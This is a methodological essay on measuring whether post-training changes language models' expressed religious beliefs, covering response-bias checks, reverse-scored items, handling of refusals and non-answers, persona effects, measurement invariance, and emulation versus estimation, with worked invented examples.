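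One of the first systematic tests for human response biases in language models compared nine models' answers to 2,578 pairs of questions. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the models generally didn't show the biases that people show. Training on human preferences made them less sensitive to changes that sway people, but more sensitive to changes that people ignore, such as typing errors. The evidence on models' tendency to agree was thin because, as Braun notes, it came from only 176 questions with phrases like "wouldn't you say", where it isn't always clear what a yes means.

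Most paraphrases don't move a model's answer from belief to disbelief. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight versions of the prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56% of World Values Survey questions. But for 96% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or the one next to it. Wording is therefore more likely to explain a shift of one step than a shift across the whole scale.

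Naming a religious group can also affect the answer. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared how close people and 11 models said they could imagine being to various people, on a scale from "should not come to Germany" to "family member". People gave Muslims lower ratings, while some models rated Muslims above people with no religion. The researchers suspect that mentioning a minority triggers socially desirable answers learned in post-training. The same effect could influence answers to the GSS question about letting a Muslim clergyman speak in public, so a shift on that question may not reflect a change in belief.

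### What a random respondent scores

On a scale from 0 to $m$, an answer of $x$ to a reverse-worded item scores $m - x$. Random answers average $m/2$, and reversing them leaves that average unchanged. The random-answer control is therefore $m/2$, or 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, however many items are reversed.

Now take a respondent who gives the same answer $c$ to everything. It scores $c$ on the ordinary items and $m - c$ on the reversed ones. If half the items are reversed, the average is

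$$\frac{c + (m - c)}{2} = \frac{m}{2}$$

On a balanced scale, where half the items are reverse-scored, a respondent that strongly agrees with everything scores 2.5, the midpoint between 0 and 5. If only one item in five were reversed, the same respondent would score 4 and look devout.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) separates these cases with an index that averages the raw answers to the two kinds of item, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and subtracts 0.5.

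| Respondent | Ordinary items (raw) | Reversed items (raw) | Scale score | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Strongly agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Consistent believer | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Believer in half the runs, atheist in the other half | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The last row fairly describes what a base model might do, since such a model imitates many different writers. Its averages match the random respondent's, but the full distributions differ because the random respondent uses all six options equally, while the believer and the atheist use only the two ends.

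A noisy base model can make it look as though post-training changed a view. Suppose a model answers at random a share $\lambda$ of the time, and otherwise gives answers that average $\mu$. Its expected score is

$$(1 - \lambda)\,\mu + \lambda\,\frac{m}{2}$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 1 for both models in a pair, which is fairly firm disbelief. If the base model answers at random 80% of the time, it scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.2. If the post-trained model answers at random 10% of the time, it scores 1.15. The model appears to have moved from moderate to sceptical, a drop of 1.05 points, but the only change was how often it answered at random. On the Alive scale of the PI-18, random answers also land within half a standard deviation of the human mean.

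Questionnaires given to models do have this problem. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored 56 models twice, once on only the ordinary items and once on only the reversed items. If a bias adds $b$ to every raw answer, the first score is too high by $b$ and the second too low by $b$, so they differ by $2b$. For many models, the two scores gave quite different profiles. People's two scores are close on average, as *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already found.

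### The checks, in order

1. Shuffle the options. If they form a scale, reverse it instead, because a scrambled scale is confusing in its own right. A simple method is to use each order for half the replies. Lopez-Sola and colleagues reshuffled the options on every call in their worldview survey. Merely telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, according to *GYROval*.
2. Swap the labels separately from the order, or replace letters with numbers. Weeber and colleagues kept the numbers of their rating scales in place and reversed the phrases beside them.
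3. Paraphrase each item several times without changing its meaning, and try some paraphrases with the options reversed. Rupprecht and colleagues found that this combination disturbed the answers of eight of their nine models more than any single change did.
4. Add reverse-worded items, scored separately, and check the scoring code. In *Probable but Not Valid*, correcting two scoring mistakes, one of them a failure to reverse such items, cut an apparent rise in agreement for gpt-5.4-mini from 1.29 to 0.21.
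5. Add items with known answers, half of them true and half false. They can be about religion, as long as believers and atheists would answer alike: "Muslims fast during Ramadan" is true and "The Buddha wrote the Quran" is false. A few nonsense items help too, since any preference on them must come from the format.
6. Run all of this on both models of the pair, with identical prompts.

The known-answer items can also be used to correct the scores, though this is risky. Bhatt and Ivanova average the log-probability of each option over balanced questions and subtract that average from later answers. Suppose the average log-probability of "yes" is 0.8 below that of "no" on the balanced questions, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 on the afterlife question. The corrected probability is about 0.60, which reverses the conclusion. But when they applied a correction from one set of questions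 to another, it kept most of its benefit in only 22% of cases, and between models of the same family it did so in only 10%. A correction learned from facts about Ramadan may well be wrong for questions about God, and one learned from the base model will probably be wrong for its post-trained version.

Nonsense items are even less suitable for correcting bias. Correcting with content-free prompts such as "N/A" made the base version of Llama 3.1 8B considerably more biased on four-option questions. Both kinds of item seem better suited to detecting bias than to correcting it.

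### A shift that survives and one that doesn't

In this invented example, a researcher measures agreement with two statements on a scale from 0 to 5. With the usual prompt, agreement with each statement drops by one point.

| Version of the prompt | Afterlife: base | Afterlife: post-trained | Shift | Prayer changes events: base | Prayer changes events: post-trained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
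| Original | 2.9 | 1.9 | −1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Options reversed | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Labels swapped | 2.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Paraphrased | 3.0 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Reverse-worded | 2.6 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| **Average** | **2.76** | **1.88** | **−0.88** | **2.36** | **2.06** | **−0.30** |

The afterlife shift has the same sign in every row and never falls below 0.6 points. If repeated runs vary by much less than that, the prompt format is unlikely to explain it. The prayer shift nearly disappears when the researcher reverses the options, and changes sign with the reverse-worded item. Its average of −0.30 shouldn't count as a small shift in belief, because it depends mostly on which versions the table includes.

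The afterlife result still needs the known-answer check, because a base model that answers at random would score near 2.5 in every row. Without noise, true statements should score 5 and false ones 0, and noise shrinks this gap to $5(1 - \lambda)$. If the post-trained model gives true statements 4.8 and false ones 0.3, and the base model gives them 4.4 and 0.8, then $\lambda$ is 0.10 for the post-trained model and 0.28 for the base model. With these values, solving the earlier formula for $\mu$ gives about 2.9 for the base model and 1.8 for the post-trained one, so the shift remains and is slightly larger than it first appeared.

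If the base model instead rates true statements 2.9 and false ones 2.3, its $\lambda$ is 0.88. The formula then estimates its view of the afterlife at 4.7, but a change of 0.1 in its average score would move that estimate by 0.8. With a base model this noisy, the researcher can report the post-trained model's position but can't say what it shifted from.

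## Refusals, disclaimers and balanced answers

Checks on order, labels and wording work only when a reply contains an answer. If someone asks a post-trained model in the ordinary way whether there is life after death, it may decline to answer, say that it has no beliefs, or explain what several religions teach. Post-training can therefore change both how often a model takes a position and which position it takes, and a single survey score can mix up the two.

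### Four kinds of non-answer

These invented replies to "Is there life after death?" show the main kinds:

| Kind | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'd rather not answer questions about faith." |
| Disclaimer | "As an AI, I don't have beliefs about this." |
| Survey of views | "Christians and Muslims expect a resurrection, many Hindus and Buddhists expect rebirth, and many atheists think death is the end." |
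| Unreadable reply | "Is there a heaven? Is there a hell? Please tick one box for each." |

Unreadable replies come mostly from base models, which may continue the questionnaire instead of filling it in. An automatic judge can mistake these replies for refusals. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had this problem when they gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of harmful requests and had a judge label each reply safe or unsafe. About 30% of the base model's "safe" replies were incoherent, such as "How can I help you?", compared with under 5% for the post-trained version. They stopped counting these as safe. Without a similar correction, a religious survey could overstate how often base models decline to answer.

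Some replies belong to more than one kind. "As an AI I have no beliefs, but the evidence suggests that death is the end" contains a disclaimer and an answer, and a researcher should probably record both. "Nobody can know" is harder to classify, because it could be an agnostic's answer or a way to avoid the question. The worldview survey lists agnosticism as one of four positions on God, so a model that avoids religious disputes will probably choose the same option as a model that endorses the claim that God's existence is unknowable.

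A model may also refuse because of the set-up rather than the question. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, and then gave it the PI-18. It rejected the role in all 173 replies they recorded, although it answered all eighteen items under three other identities. Researchers who ask a model to answer as a Baptist or an atheist should check whether it rejects those roles too. Some companies also run separate filters that block text, so an empty reply may not come from the model.

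### Post-training can raise or lower the answer rate

The clearest evidence that post-training makes models less likely to take sides comes from an older pair of models, the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked both models 434 contested questions five times each, including one about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. GPT-4 sorted the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model's replies were mostly "yes" or "no", while the chat version's were mostly "both" and were about eleven times as long. Bhatia and colleagues also found that neutral replies became more common during some supervised fine-tuning.

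Lake and colleagues think the chat version kept the base model's opinions. If a base model says yes in three replies and no in two, a reader has to ask several times to see both views. The chat version puts both into one reply. They call the first pattern distributional pluralism and the second Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinions. They also got the base model to write much like the chat version by adding sample exchanges and hints to its prompt, which suggests that the model could already cover several views before post-training.

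This seems a reasonable interpretation, but a reply that gives both views usually doesn't show how often the base model gave each one. One base model might affirm an afterlife 95 times in 100 and another 55 times, yet after post-training both could say that some people believe in an afterlife and others don't. Their replies would then be indistinguishable, although post-training had moved one model much further than the other.

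On multiple-choice questions, the effect can go the other way. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested nine models on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. Where "Refused" was one of the listed options, they measured how much of the probability on all the options went to it. The three closest comparisons in their data are:

| Before tuning on human feedback | Refusal | After | Refusal |
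|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI) | 13.7% | text-davinci-001 | 1.8% |
| ada (OpenAI) | 17.1% | text-ada-001 | 16.4% |
| j1-grande (AI21 Labs) | 21.2% | j1-grande-v2-beta | 13.1% |

People refused 1.5% of the time. The refusal rate fell in all three comparisons, though hardly at all for ada. Santurkar and colleagues note that developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious issues, but the models rarely refused.

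The base models' high refusal rates may reflect random answering rather than reluctance. A respondent who picked at random among five options, one of them "Refused", would refuse 20% of the time, close to the rates for ada and j1-grande. Since base models' answers to survey questions are often nearly random, the drop from 13.7% to 1.8% could mean that the tuned model answered less randomly, not that it was more willing to give an opinion.

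The low figures may also be underestimates, because Santurkar and colleagues read only the probabilities of the answer letters, which can miss refusals. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B refused in writing to answer any of the 895 questions in a set on moral scenarios. Reading the first-token probabilities still produced an answer letter for every question.

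### Refusals in newer models

Refusal rates in newer models vary widely by model and subject. Howard and colleagues asked models that can interpret images about the values of people pictured in various settings. Qwen2.5-VL never refused, while InternVL3-8B refused 22% of the time. Nearly all of InternVL3-8B's refusals concerned political values, where it refused 65% of the time, compared with under 1% for moral and ethical values. Its refusal rate for political values also depended on the place of worship in the picture, from 52% for a Hindu temple to 72% for a Christian church.

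These figures are about guessing other people's values, so they are only a rough guide to questions about God, but they suggest that naming a religion can affect whether a model answers at all. Wingate and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2024 study by Plaza-del-Arco and others, in which refusals by Llama and Mistral models rose sharply for Judaism and Islam. If post-training makes a model decline questions about Islam but not about Christianity, the average over the questions it still answers will cover a different set of religions from the base model's average.

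A model may take sides on one contested question and not on another. When *The Economist* asked whether children should be taught that gender identity can differ from biological sex, ChatGPT generally agreed and Grok objected. Claude set out the arguments for and against without taking a side, according to the article quoted by Why Evolution Is True. But Claude partially disagreed that very rich people usually deserve their success.

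Earlier conversation can also lead a model to refuse. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 talk to each other for 60 messages, then gave the model the worldview survey with that dialogue still in its context. It declined all 42 questions, although it answered all of them when the dialogue was absent. In one refusal, it cited what the conversation had established about the limits of its self-knowledge and wrote, "I won't return to performing certainty about things I'm uncertain about." The researchers excluded Haiku from their analysis of how dialogue changes worldviews, so those results describe only models that kept answering.

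### How much the missing answers could matter

Suppose a researcher asks a matched pair about life after death many times, with these invented results:

- The base model gives an answer in 95% of its replies, and 60% of those answers affirm an afterlife.
- The post-trained model gives an answer in 40% of its replies, and 30% of those answers affirm one.

Among replies that contain an answer, the share affirming an afterlife falls by 30 percentage points after post-training. But this excludes the 60% of the post-trained model's replies that don't contain an answer. To bound their effect, let $a$ be the share of replies that contain an answer and $r$ the share of those answers that affirm. The total share affirming would be between $ar$, if every non-answer would have been a no, and $ar + (1 - a)$, if every one would have been a yes.

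For the base model, these limits are 0.57 and 0.62. For the post-trained model, they are 0.12 and 0.72. The change therefore lies between

$$0.12 - 0.62 = -0.50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.72 - 0.57 = +0.15$$

So the data are compatible with a fall of 50 points, a rise of 15, or anything in between. The range is 65 points wide because the two models' non-answer rates, 5% and 60%, add up to 65%. It doesn't include sampling error or any effect of the prompt.

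Other ways of treating the non-answers give a single number, but the number depends on the choice:

| Treatment of non-answers | Base | Post-trained | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| Count them as not affirming | 57% | 12% | −45 |
| Count each as half a yes | 59.5% | 42% | −17.5 |
| Allow for any answer | 57–62% | 12–72% | −50 to +15 |

The fall of 45 points is correct as a description of what users would read. But denials also fell, from 38% of all replies to 28%. Someone who looked only at affirmations might conclude that the model had lost its faith, while someone who looked only at denials might conclude that it had become less of an atheist. We can divide the 45 points into a part from answering less often and a part from answering differently:

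$$a_P r_P - a_B r_B = \underbrace{(a_P - a_B)\,r_B}_{-0.33} + \underbrace{a_P\,(r_P - r_B)}_{-0.12}$$

By this calculation, about three quarters of the fall comes from the lower answer rate. Reversing the two steps would give −0.165 and −0.285 instead, so the split is only approximate.

We can't rule out the extreme cases, even though a rise of 15 points requires every non-answer to have replaced a yes and only 30% of the model's actual answers were yes. The answers it would have given in those cases may differ from the ones it did give. Raters might have marked down replies that promised heaven more often than replies that mentioned a lack of evidence for it. The model could then have learned to give a survey of views in just those cases where it would otherwise have said yes.

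Narrower assumptions about the non-answers give a narrower range. If between 10% and 60% of the post-trained model's non-answers would have been yes, its overall yes rate lies between 18% and 48%, and the change from the base model lies between −44 and −9 percentage points. A higher answer rate would also narrow the range. If the post-trained model had answered 62% of the time, with the same 30% of answers affirming, its yes rate would be below the base model's even if every missing reply were counted as yes.

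It is also unclear what a "missing answer" is for a model. A person who refuses to tell a pollster whether they believe in heaven presumably has some view, but a model that replies by summarizing several views may have no underlying answer. The bounds make sense only if we define the missing answer as whatever the model would say in reply to a specified follow-up, such as "Please answer yes or no."

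Non-answers can distort a scale's average even if the remaining answers don't change. Suppose a base model affirms five items about God and the afterlife 60% of the time and five about ghosts and astrology 20% of the time, for an average of 40%. The post-trained model declines all the items about God and the afterlife but answers the others as before. Its average over the answered items is 20%, so belief appears to have halved.

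One solution is to use only the questions that both models answer, but this tends to remove the most sensitive ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey and dropped every question that at least one model refused completely. The dropped questions included the two that respondents skipped most often. They asked for respondents' position on the political left–right scale (14.9% gave no answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%).

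Automatic retries, like those in the worldview survey, can hide non-answers almost completely. Suppose the limit is eight attempts, as it was there, and a model writes an unreadable refusal 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that all eight fail is

$$0.6^8 \approx 0.017$$

The finished data would then show an answer about 98% of the time, even though the model answered only 40% of the time on a single attempt. Lopez-Sola and colleagues mention that a few questions in three of their conditions used up all their retries, but without the number of attempts we can't tell how much reluctance is hidden in the other results. The bounds calculation needs the answer rate from the first attempt.

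### Forced choice

Researchers can reduce non-answers by listing the options and telling the model to pick one. Both of the main studies of religious and metaphysical answers did this. The PI-18's six answer options include no midpoint, so a model that leans neither way on whether everything happens for a reason has to choose "slightly agree" or "slightly disagree". A habit of choosing one over the other would look like a weak belief.

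The effect of forcing an answer also depends on how many options the model may select. In the worldview survey, a model can select both a human and a transcendent source of morality, but it has to choose between spiritualism and materialism. A model that avoids taking sides can therefore endorse a transcendent source of morality without rejecting a human one, but it has to reject materialism to endorse a spiritual dimension of reality. Its answers may look inconsistent even though it is equally cautious on both questions.

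The answers a model gives when instructed to choose are genuine expressed positions, but users may rarely see them in ordinary conversation. A base model may also ignore the instruction, in which case the instruction can raise only the post-trained model's answer rate.

Forced choice doesn't remove every refusal either. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models answered a survey about abortion as 627 different women and were told to choose exactly one option per item. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still refused for 8 to 10% of the women in each of three runs, while no other model refused. It refused at least once for 75% of the women whose race was given as "Other", compared with 8% of the white women. Some refusal messages cited promoting abortion as the reason, while others cited stigmatising options or the involvement of a minor. If refusals on a religious survey are also concentrated in certain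 groups, an average that leaves them out will underrepresent those groups.

Kim and colleagues went further and weakened refusal inside the models themselves, but the answers then come from an altered model.

### A "no view" option

Another remedy is to add an option such as "no view", like the "don't know" that Pew's telephone respondents could give. Researchers can then count refusals, and a model that would otherwise decline doesn't have to answer "no".

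However, a noisy base model will sometimes pick the new option by chance. If the options are "yes", "no" and "no view", a model that answers at random 30% of the time will choose "no view" in about 10% of its replies from noise alone. If post-training removes the noise, the measured rate of "no view" will fall, as the refusal rate may have done in OpenAI's early models.

Wang and colleagues tested something similar on post-trained models by adding "Refuse", "I don't know" and "No correct answer" to knowledge questions. For the Llama 2 and Gemma models, the first-token answer changed on up to nearly 70% of questions. The choices were spread fairly evenly across the three new options, so some may have been chance. The written answers changed much less, and Llama 2 7B mostly kept refusing where it had refused before. For Mistral 7B, by contrast, both kinds of answer changed on about a quarter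 of the questions. Written answers therefore seem the better way to measure whether a model picks a "no view" option, at least for older models like these.

The wording of the option matters too. Choosing "I don't know" means admitting ignorance, which an agnostic might accept but a model that disclaims all beliefs might not. "I'd rather not say" suggests that the model has an answer it is withholding. Adding any option that the people in the human sample didn't have also makes the human norm less useful.

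### Reporting the answer rate separately

A researcher can also leave the questions as they are and separately report how often each model answers and what it says when it does. Santurkar and colleagues did this by excluding "Refused" from the opinion scores and comparing refusal rates on their own. They kept hedges such as "Neither good nor bad" in the opinion scores, at the middle of the scale.

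Giving refusals and inconsistent choices the same label can hide why a result was recorded as a tie. For example, the Center for AI Safety's dashboard on which countries models favour records a "tie" both when a model refuses to choose and when its choice changes after the countries swap places, which is a sign of position bias.

Separate reporting distorts the data least, but it makes the estimate less precise. If the post-trained model answers in only 40 of 100 replies, the standard error of its 30% is about 7 points, compared with less than 5 if all 100 replies had contained an answer. The 30% also describes only the replies that contain an answer, so the bounds should appear next to it.

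It is probably best to ask for free text first and then force a choice in a follow-up. Suppose the post-trained model in the example then affirms an afterlife in 35% of all cases. If its earlier answers stay the same, 23 of those 35 points come from the 60% of replies that had been non-answers, so about 38% of those non-answers became yes. That is close enough to the 30% yes rate among its unforced answers to make a rise in belief very unlikely under this follow-up. The researcher should put the same follow-up to the base model and report both models' results before and after it.

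### Whether balance is itself a position

These methods count replies that survey several views, but they don't settle what those replies mean. Santurkar and colleagues write that any response, "including refusal", encodes an opinion. Wingate and colleagues write that "secularism is not necessarily neutrality" and cite research concluding that complete neutrality may be impossible.

Choosing which questions deserve a survey of views, and which views to include, depends on judgements about what is reasonable to believe. A chatbot asked whether werewolves exist will probably say no without explaining what believers in werewolves think. When it surveys views on the afterlife, it treats that question as open, which many devout Muslims and many firm atheists would deny. Churches teach the resurrection of Jesus as fact, but "Christians believe that Jesus rose from the dead" presents it as one group's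 opinion.

The opposing view is that balance is a rule of conduct. A nurse may be certain there is a heaven and still not say so to a dying patient who hasn't asked for religious comfort. We wouldn't infer from this silence that the nurse is agnostic. Similarly, developers may want a model to leave religious questions to the user, whatever it would say if pressed.

Developers have a practical reason for such a rule, because chatbots can change people's minds. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), a post from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes an experiment by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and others. People talked about politics with models that had instructions to include their own "subjective thoughts", but not to persuade anyone. Afterwards, people of all political leanings were up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for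 Biden. An effect of that size on religious belief would matter a good deal across the millions of people who ask chatbots about religion. No such effect has been shown for religion, though, and Wingate and colleagues would reply that leaving religion out can also influence people.

Both sides may be right about different models, and researchers can partly test which description fits a given model. If a model's balanced answers amount to agnosticism, it should agree that nobody can know whether there is life after death, even when the format changes. If it is following a rule of conduct, it should be as reluctant to endorse that statement as any other answer to the question, and it may take a clearer position in a plain transcript where it isn't answering as an assistant.

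Asking the model why it won't answer is less useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 attributed its refusal to having no grounds for confident answers to deeply contested questions, but the same was presumably true when it answered all 42 questions without the dialogue.

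## What the answers can be said to measure

Suppose a matched pair passes every check so far. The post-trained model agrees less that there is life after death, even with reordered options and new wordings, and both models answer nearly every time. The conclusion that post-training changed the model's view of the afterlife still assumes that both sets of answers come from the same sort of respondent, and that the items measure the same thing in each.

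### Whose answers they are

Because a base model imitates many writers, a hundred replies to one item are somewhat like replies from a hundred people. A post-trained model answers nearly every time as the assistant. In this invented example, respondents rate "There is life after death" from 0 to 5:

| Kind of writer | Score | Share of base model's replies | Share of post-trained model's replies |
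|---|---|---|---|
| Churchgoer | 4.5 | 50% | 5% |
| Undecided | 2.5 | 30% | 90% |
| Atheist | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| **Average score** | | **3.1** | **2.5** |

The average score is $\sum_c w_c s_c$, where $w_c$ is the share of replies in the voice of character $c$ and $s_c$ is that character's score. Here the average falls by 0.6 points because post-training changed the shares, while each character's score stayed the same. The same fall could have occurred if the shares had stayed the same and the scores had dropped, with even the churchgoers expressing doubts. We can't distinguish these cases from the two averages alone.

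One way to test whether post-training changed the model's default respondent, or also how it portrays a particular kind of person, is to specify the respondent. The researcher starts an interview in which the respondent mentions going to church every Sunday, and has both the base model and the post-trained model continue it. If both give the churchgoer a 4.5, the default respondent has probably changed. If the base model gives a 4.5 and the post-trained model gives a 3.5, the post-trained model also portrays churchgoers differently.

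Someone who asks a chatbot about a dead parent gets the assistant's answer whether post-training has removed the model's ability to answer as a religious believer or only made such answers rarer. The difference matters more for predicting how the model will answer other prompts, because answers that have only become rarer should be easy to bring back.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training roughly amounts to selecting one character, which they call the Assistant, from the many that the network learned to simulate. They compare the network to an author. A novelist can write a character who believes in ghosts without sharing the belief. Similarly, they attribute beliefs to the Assistant but are wary of attributing them to the network.

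Some of the evidence from Marks and colleagues suggests how religious answers could shift by accident. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, the number in the 1880s. Their explanation is that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like whoever would give that reply, and people who used those bird names mostly lived in the nineteenth century. Such a character would presumably also be fairly devout. By the same reasoning, if careful academics in the pretraining text tend to be less religious, training on replies that sound like theirs could make the Assistant less religious, even if none of the replies are about God. This is speculative, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

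### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a similar worry when they compare groups of people. They call a scale measurement invariant if people with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue against using human tests on AI, write the condition as

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

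where $X$ stands for the answers, $\xi$ for the trait, $g$ for the group and $F$ for the distribution. In the simplest model, the answer to item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, $\alpha_i$ is the item's starting level, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Invariance means that the loading, the starting level and the distribution of the noise are the same in both groups.

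For the Alive item "The universe needs me for something important", $\xi$ could be how far a respondent treats the universe as having purposes. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1 for the writers a base model imitates, a $\xi$ of 3 produces an answer of 3. An assistant that describes itself as a program might have the same $\xi$ and $\lambda$ but an $\alpha$ of −2, and answer 1. The loading $\lambda$ can also change. If the assistant strongly disagrees with the item no matter how purposeful its other answers make the universe sound, $\lambda$ is 0 and the item is useless for measuring the trait.

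To compare averages, a researcher needs equal loadings and equal starting levels. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. It lets a researcher compare how the trait relates to other things in each group, but not how high the groups score. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume invariance even between language models with different amounts of fine-tuning, such as the two in a matched pair.

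Testing for invariance within a single pair is difficult because researchers normally estimate the loadings from correlations between items across hundreds of people. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked each PI-18 item separately, so the base version of Llama may have imitated a new writer for every item. If half of its writers agreed with every statement that the world is alive and the other half rejected them all, the answers would correlate perfectly when each writer filled in the whole scale, but not at all when a new writer answered each item.

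Putting the whole questionnaire into one document would keep the same writer throughout, but earlier answers would influence later ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the number of items grew. Post-trained models pose the opposite problem, since their answers vary so little between runs that there is hardly anything to correlate.

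With many models the comparison becomes feasible, and the results so far are discouraging. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* compares each respondent's average raw answer on ordinary items with the average on reverse-worded ones. A trait $\theta$ moves the two averages in opposite directions, while a response bias $b$ moves them the same way. If the trait and the bias are unrelated, the covariance between the two averages across respondents is

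$$\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The two averages therefore correlate negatively when respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively when they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 post-trained models. Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% of the variation between models. The sample contained no base models, so we don't know whether post-training creates this bias, reduces it or leaves it unchanged.

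The PI-18 scales differ in how well they cancel such a bias. Safe has three ordinary and three reversed items, Enticing has four and three, and Alive has four and one. If post-training made a model one point more inclined to disagree with everything, the changes would be:

- Safe: (−3 + 3) / 6 = 0
- Enticing: (−4 + 3) / 7 ≈ −0.14
- Alive: (−4 + 1) / 5 = −0.60

So of the three scales, Alive, the one closest to religion, can most easily fall without any change in outlook. But Llama's Safe score fell too, which a uniform bias of this kind can't explain.

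High agreement among a scale's items doesn't establish what the scale measures. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this agreement, was 0.85 to 0.96 for the models on instruments with few or no reversed items, but around zero or below on balanced instruments. Only one in five items on the Alive scale is reversed, so its alpha could be high just because a model gives similar ratings regardless of what the items say.

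It may be unfair to require strict invariance of language models when some human surveys don't have it. *GYROval* gives the example of an index of "emancipative" values, which concern personal freedom, based on the World Values Survey. The full index isn't invariant across countries; only its questions about personal choices such as abortion are. The index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the strict requirement, but other researchers have shown that ignoring it can distort conclusions. For a matched pair, a reasonable compromise is to publish the shift for every item. If agreement falls on items with different wordings and assumptions, a changed starting level on one of them can't explain the drop across them all.

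### Emulation and estimation

A model can also describe people's opinions accurately but give different answers itself. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separate two tasks. In emulation, the model answers as individual people and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states directly what percentage of people would choose each option.

They used 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and three matched pairs. For emulation, the base models continued an interview, while the post-trained models had instructions to simulate a survey participant. Each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question, and a judge model matched these to Pew's options. The researchers did this for Americans in general and for six groups, including Republicans and Protestants. These are the average Wasserstein distances from people's answers,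 where lower is closer:

| Pair | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Spreading the answers evenly over the options would give a distance of 0.582. The post-trained versions of Qwen and the larger Olmo did worse than that when simulating Americans, yet they described Americans' opinions better than their base versions did, so they had evidently kept the information. Their simulated participants had become repetitive. Even at a temperature of 1.5, their replies to the same question shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as the base models' replies did.

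Grief-Albert and colleagues connect this to the persona account. A post-trained model that plays a Republican may be the assistant playing a Republican, in which case all its answers pass through one character. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that post-training makes output less varied without involving any characters.

The distinction should also apply to religion. A post-trained model might correctly estimate that about 80% of Americans believe in life after death while rejecting it in its own answers, so a large distance from people's answers doesn't show that the model lacks information about what people believe. Researchers can easily check for this information by following each item with "What percentage of American adults would say yes?" If the two models in a pair give similar estimates but their own answers differ, post-training changed the expressed position but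 largely preserved the information about believers.

The sizes of the effects may not carry over to questions about religion. None of the 59 questions was about religion, which appeared only in the description of the simulated respondent. The prompts also differed within each pair, so some of the gap could come from the format. A typical belief survey sets a third task, because the model is not told to simulate an American. A post-trained model may play a Baptist convincingly when asked to, but otherwise reply that it has no religious beliefs.

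The churchgoer test is also harder to interpret because post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. A post-trained model's simulated churchgoer could therefore score higher than a base model's just because the portrayal is exaggerated.

### Beliefs, quasi-beliefs and text

Even if the items worked identically in both models, it would be unclear whether the answers express beliefs. On the functional definition that Lopez-Sola and colleagues use, that depends on how well such beliefs would explain and predict what the model does. Chalmers's notion of a quasi-belief is similar but more cautious, because it leaves open whether the belief is genuine. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Someone who thinks that machines can't believe anything can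 therefore still accept that a chatbot quasi-believes that Paris is in France.

Chalmers argues that a model can be interpreted in this way despite its inconsistencies, as long as a core of its behaviour is consistent. The model may still be too erratic on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them, and religion could be one of those subjects. If a model affirms an afterlife under one wording of a question and denies it under the next, it has no quasi-belief about an afterlife for post-training to change.

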